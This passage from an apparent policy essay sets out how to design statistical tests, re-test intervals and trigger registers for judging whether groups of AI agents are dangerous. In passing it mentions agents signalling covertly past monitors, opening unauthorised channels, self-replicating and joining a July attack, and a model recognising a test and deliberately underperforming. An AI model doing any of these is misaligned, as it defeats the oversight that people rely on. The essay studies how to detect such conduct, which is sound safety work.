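The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. If 30 runs produce no successes, the true rate could still be as high as about 10% (9.5% by the exact formula), and after 300 runs with no successes it could still be as high as 1%.

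Drug regulators use the same rule, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. They also use it to assign a frequency to side effects that appear only after approval, which can make a rare effect look more common than it is. The 10% is therefore an upper limit, not an estimate. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that when a study finds no harm, readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, how many patients they studied and for how long. An AI test with poor elicitation has not looked thoroughly, however many runs it includes.

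Assessors of groups can easily miscount n, the number of independent trials. Thirty runs with ten agents each are 30 trials, not 300, because the agents in a run affect one another. Kaur likewise counts a hundred probes as one trial when an expert adapts each probe to the model's last answer. Repeating a task also adds less information than trying a new one. METR found that GPT-5 either always succeeded or always failed on many tasks near its time horizon. If that held for every task, three attempts at each of ten tasks would amount to ten trials, and finding no incidents would still be compatible with a true rate as high as 26%.

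Kaur's most useful suggestion for expensive tests is to make each run more informative. Let q₁ be the chance that a dangerous system succeeds in a run and q₀ the chance that an acceptable one does. After n runs without a success, the odds of danger change by a factor of:

((1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀))^n

If a dangerous group shows a warning sign in 1% of runs (q₁) and an acceptable group shows it in 0.5% (q₀), it takes 915 clean runs to cut the odds that a group is dangerous a hundredfold. If those rates are 90% and 10%, it takes three. A group run may cost thousands of dollars, so assessors should put their effort into finding a test in which a dangerous group would almost always show the warning sign and an acceptable one almost never would.

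To estimate q₁, a tester needs a positive control, a system known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur notes that laboratories often build such systems but rarely report how often the test detects them. For groups, the control could be a team that receives the missing step from its testers. If this team succeeds in only 3 of 10 runs, an ordinary team's failure isn't very reassuring.

The rule of three also helps assessors set the decision rule. The table shows how often they would reopen the verdict under two versions of that rule for the replication test.

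| True success rate | At least 1 success in 30 runs | At least 2 successes in 60 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | 12% |
| 5% | 79% | 81% |
| 10% | 96% | 99% |

The example entry uses 60 runs because doubling the number of runs halves the false alarms without increasing the share of dangerous cases missed. The test still misses a true rate of 5% about one time in five.

### Signposts, triggers and sell-by dates

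Testing can't cover everything a verdict depends on, such as assumptions about how people will use the agents. Military and water planners have developed methods for tracking assumptions like these.

In Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning*, planners first list a plan's assumptions. They then pick out those that are both load-bearing (the plan fails without them) and vulnerable (events could overturn them). They give each of these a signpost, an event or threshold that shows the assumption is broken or dangerously weak. Someone who plans dinner on a patio assumes good weather, and a forecast of rain is the signpost. Planners can also take shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

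OpenAI's July tests depended on the assumption that agents couldn't reach each other. The assumption was load-bearing because the tests were meant for isolated agents, and vulnerable because agents had exchanged messages in May. If OpenAI had written it down, any message between agents would have been the natural signpost, and the staff who ran the July tests would have known why a message mattered. OpenAI could also have strengthened the isolation as a shaping action and prepared a way to stop every agent within minutes as a hedging action.

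*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) identifies two assumptions behind many safety arguments. The first is that a model that doesn't show an ability in tests probably can't cause harm with it, and the second is that evaluators will see precursors before a dangerous ability arrives. Both are open to doubt, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 found secret partners only when it had guidance, and Mythos 5's ability to pool facts jumped with little warning. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that developers should have to state and justify such assumptions. Assessors who publish a verdict should also give each assumption a signpost, an observation that would show it is failing.

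In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) add estimates of when a policy will stop meeting its objectives. They separate the signpost, which planners track, from the trigger, the value at which planners have to act. A policy reaches its tipping point when it no longer meets its objectives, and its sell-by date is when this happens. For a large Dutch lake that protects against floods and stores fresh water, they estimated that the existing plan would probably be good enough for about 30 years, and that improvements could add roughly ten more.

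A verdict of "not yet dangerous" also has a sell-by date, after which the risk may no longer be acceptable. Haasnoot and colleagues typically use the median or a quartile of the possible dates, and consider roughly correct timing good enough. That is reasonable when the range is 40 to 60 years and responding takes only a few, but for AI agents the whole range may be shorter than the time needed to respond.

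### When to test again

The re-test interval follows from the safety margin, the distance between the latest result and the trigger level:

interval = (margin in doublings) × (doubling time) − (time needed to test and respond)

Suppose the latest measured time horizon is 16 hours, the trigger is 64 hours, and testing and responding take 90 days. The margin is log₂(64 / 16), or two doublings.

| Doubling time | Days until the trigger level | Re-test within |
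|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 122 | 32 days |
| 89 days | 178 | 88 days |
| 3.6 months | 219 | 129 days |
| 4 months | 243 | 153 days |
| 7 months | 426 | 336 days |

The fast end of the range should set the test date because testing too late is much worse than testing too early. If the assessor waits 153 days and the horizon doubles every 89 days, agents reach 64 hours on day 178, but the response isn't ready until day 243. For those 65 days, agents are past the trigger without the new safeguards, and their horizon grows to about 106 hours. If the assessor tests after 88 days and the horizon doubles every four months, the test is only 65 days earlier than necessary.

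If the 65 unprotected days are 20 times as bad as testing early (an invented ratio), the shorter interval is the better choice when the fast rate has more than about a 5% chance of being right. An assessor could use the fastest rate to which they give at least a 5% or 10% chance, and publish the reasoning. Planning for the fastest rate anyone can imagine could leave too little time for careful testing. At a doubling time of two months, the assessor would have to test after 32 days, and Anthropic found that even a three-month schedule led to rushed testing.

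The formula also treats the latest result as exact. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so its upper end was already above this trigger. A cautious assessor would measure the margin from the upper end. If the upper end is 32 hours, only one doubling is left before the trigger, and at 89 days per doubling the testing interval comes to minus one day. A negative interval means the response has to start now, without waiting for another test.

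The same thing happens as agents improve. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of one work week, about 40 hours, gives an interval of minus 30 days at the 89-day rate and about minus 7 days at the four-month rate. An assessor who had registered the 64-hour trigger in the spring would already have to be preparing safeguards or explaining publicly why 64 hours was the wrong level.

Assessors should count the 88 days from when the developer finishes training the model, not from when the report appears. If the assessor publishes a result 30 days after training ends, only 58 days remain.

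### A sample register

An assessor can collect the triggers in a public register. The numbers below are illustrative, and each row would need the nine fields used in the replication example.

| Indicator | Fixed test | Runs | Trigger | What follows | Verdict lapses after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Pairs of agents and a single agent on the same *CooperBench* tasks | 250 tasks each | Pairs reach 80% of the single agent's success rate | Retest harmful tasks that agents have to share | 6 months |
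| Task length | METR's tasks, November 2026 version | 6 per task | A 50% horizon of 64 hours | Prepare safeguards and test groups on the longest tasks | 88 days, from a result of 16 hours |
| Covert signalling | Passing on a confidential finding past a fixed open-weight monitor | 100 | The partner chooses correctly in 50% of runs, against 25% by guessing | Stop counting message monitoring as a safeguard | 4 months |
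| Replication | The whole chain, on machines with ordinary defences | 60 | 2 successes | Measure the reproduction number in an isolated network | 3 months |
| Incidents | Logs of agents' actions, sorted by severity | All agent-hours | One joint action outside the task, or twice as many unauthorised channels per million agent-hours | Pause the agents involved and reopen the verdict within a week | 1 month |

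Any one trigger is enough to reopen the verdict. Requiring two would reduce false alarms, but it could miss a real danger because the indicators cover different ones. The July attack, for example, involved no self-replication. Averaging the indicators into one score would be even worse. Gringras tried to combine four safety benchmarks into one number and estimated its reliability at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.88.

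GPT-5.6 Sol had a 99% success rate in a similar test and would probably set off the covert-signalling trigger, so an assessor who relies on reading agents' messages should reopen the verdict today.

The register also has to name who will do the monitoring. *Designing monitoring arrangements for collaborative learning about adaptation pathways* addresses who should monitor what, when and for whom. An outside institute could run the tests for the first four rows, but only the developer has the logs for the fifth.

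### Events that should reopen a verdict early

The re-test interval assumes smooth growth. Some events change the risk overnight, so the register needs triggers that don't wait for a date.

The most obvious trigger is a new model, and it should apply when staff first use the model, not when the public does. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes that companies check their tripwires before they deploy a system internally. A trigger tied to public releases would have missed the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. A major improvement to an old model's agent software should count as a new model too.

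A new channel shared by agents can matter as much as a new model. A verdict based on isolated agents no longer applies once they share a forum, file store or message tool, whether the company provides it or the agents set it up themselves.

Risk also rises with the number of agents running at once, partly because the number of possible pairs grows much faster. A hundred agents form 4,950 pairs, and 10,000 agents form almost 50 million. A register could require assessors to reopen the verdict each time the number of agents running at once doubles, provided that the developer reports that number.

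Finally, a test can saturate, meaning that the strongest models score too high for it to measure how capable they are. The assessor should decide beforehand what counts as saturation, for example a success rate of 80% or a result beyond the longest tasks the test can measure. A saturated test can still show that a model is weak, but it can't support a verdict of "not yet dangerous" for the strongest models. If no harder test is ready, the result should be "inconclusive", and the verdict lapses on its expiry date.

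### Would the triggers survive contact with developers?

Once assessors publish a level, developers know exactly what result to aim for. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues recall that Volkswagen manipulated its diesel emissions tests, and that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites Schuett's argument that the high cost of a pause encourages AI developers to comply only superficially with safety commitments.

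Assessors can partly remedy this by publishing the level and the decision rule but keeping the tasks secret. They publish a hash of the tasks at the start and the tasks themselves once they are out of use, so anyone can check that the tasks didn't change. Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep such hidden test sets. This doesn't stop a model from recognising a test and deliberately doing badly. In that case the positive control makes the test look better than it is, because the control tries to succeed and the model doesn't. The incident row offers some protection, since it covers agents at their normal work.

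Fixed levels also become outdated, and sometimes a test turns out to measure the wrong thing. After registering the study, Gringras discovered that a set of questions meant to measure sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) didn't measure it. An addendum to the public plan introduced a new set, and the old questions became a control. The study of agent economies had three amendments, one because a provider rejected a setting the plan required. In each case, the public record shows that the amendment came before the runs it affected. An assessor can do the same by changing a level only for future tests, giving the reason, and reporting new results against both the old and new levels for a while.

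That last step guards against raising the levels whenever a model approaches them. A LessWrong post, *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, argues that AI models have already done, or nearly done, things that someone writing such commitments in 2020 would have thought justified a pause. It calls on companies to act as if they had made those commitments. The argument depends on a guess about what people would have written, and others will guess differently. A dated register would show what people had actually promised, though not whether the promise was wise.

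If the true replication rate is a tolerable 1%, the rule of two successes in 60 runs raises an alarm 12% of the time, so four tests a year give a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. An assessor who publishes that figure beforehand loses less credibility when an alarm proves false.

Requiring a second alarm, from 60 new runs, before doing anything would cut the chance of acting on a false alarm to about 1.5%, but it would also cut the chance of catching a true rate of 5% from 81% to 65%. It is better to take minor precautions after the first alarm, such as limiting how many agents can share a channel, and more disruptive ones after the second. Simulations could help to choose the trigger levels. Raso, Kwakkel and Timmermans, in *Assessing the capacity of adaptive policy pathways to adapt on time*, map trigger values to their outcomes to see whether a climate plan would adapt in time. The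 same exercise with invented histories of AI progress would show which triggers come too late.

The hardest objection to answer is that developers control access to their models. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time. No trigger can go off if the assessor can't run the test. The expiry date helps, because a developer that refuses access until the verdict expires in March no longer has a valid one. The assessor can also register the minimum access a test requires, and record the result as inconclusive if the developer gives less.

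A developer that lets its verdict lapse mostly risks bad publicity, unless someone else requires a current one. A regulator could require one before a company runs thousands of connected agents, and insurers or large customers could ask for one in their contracts.
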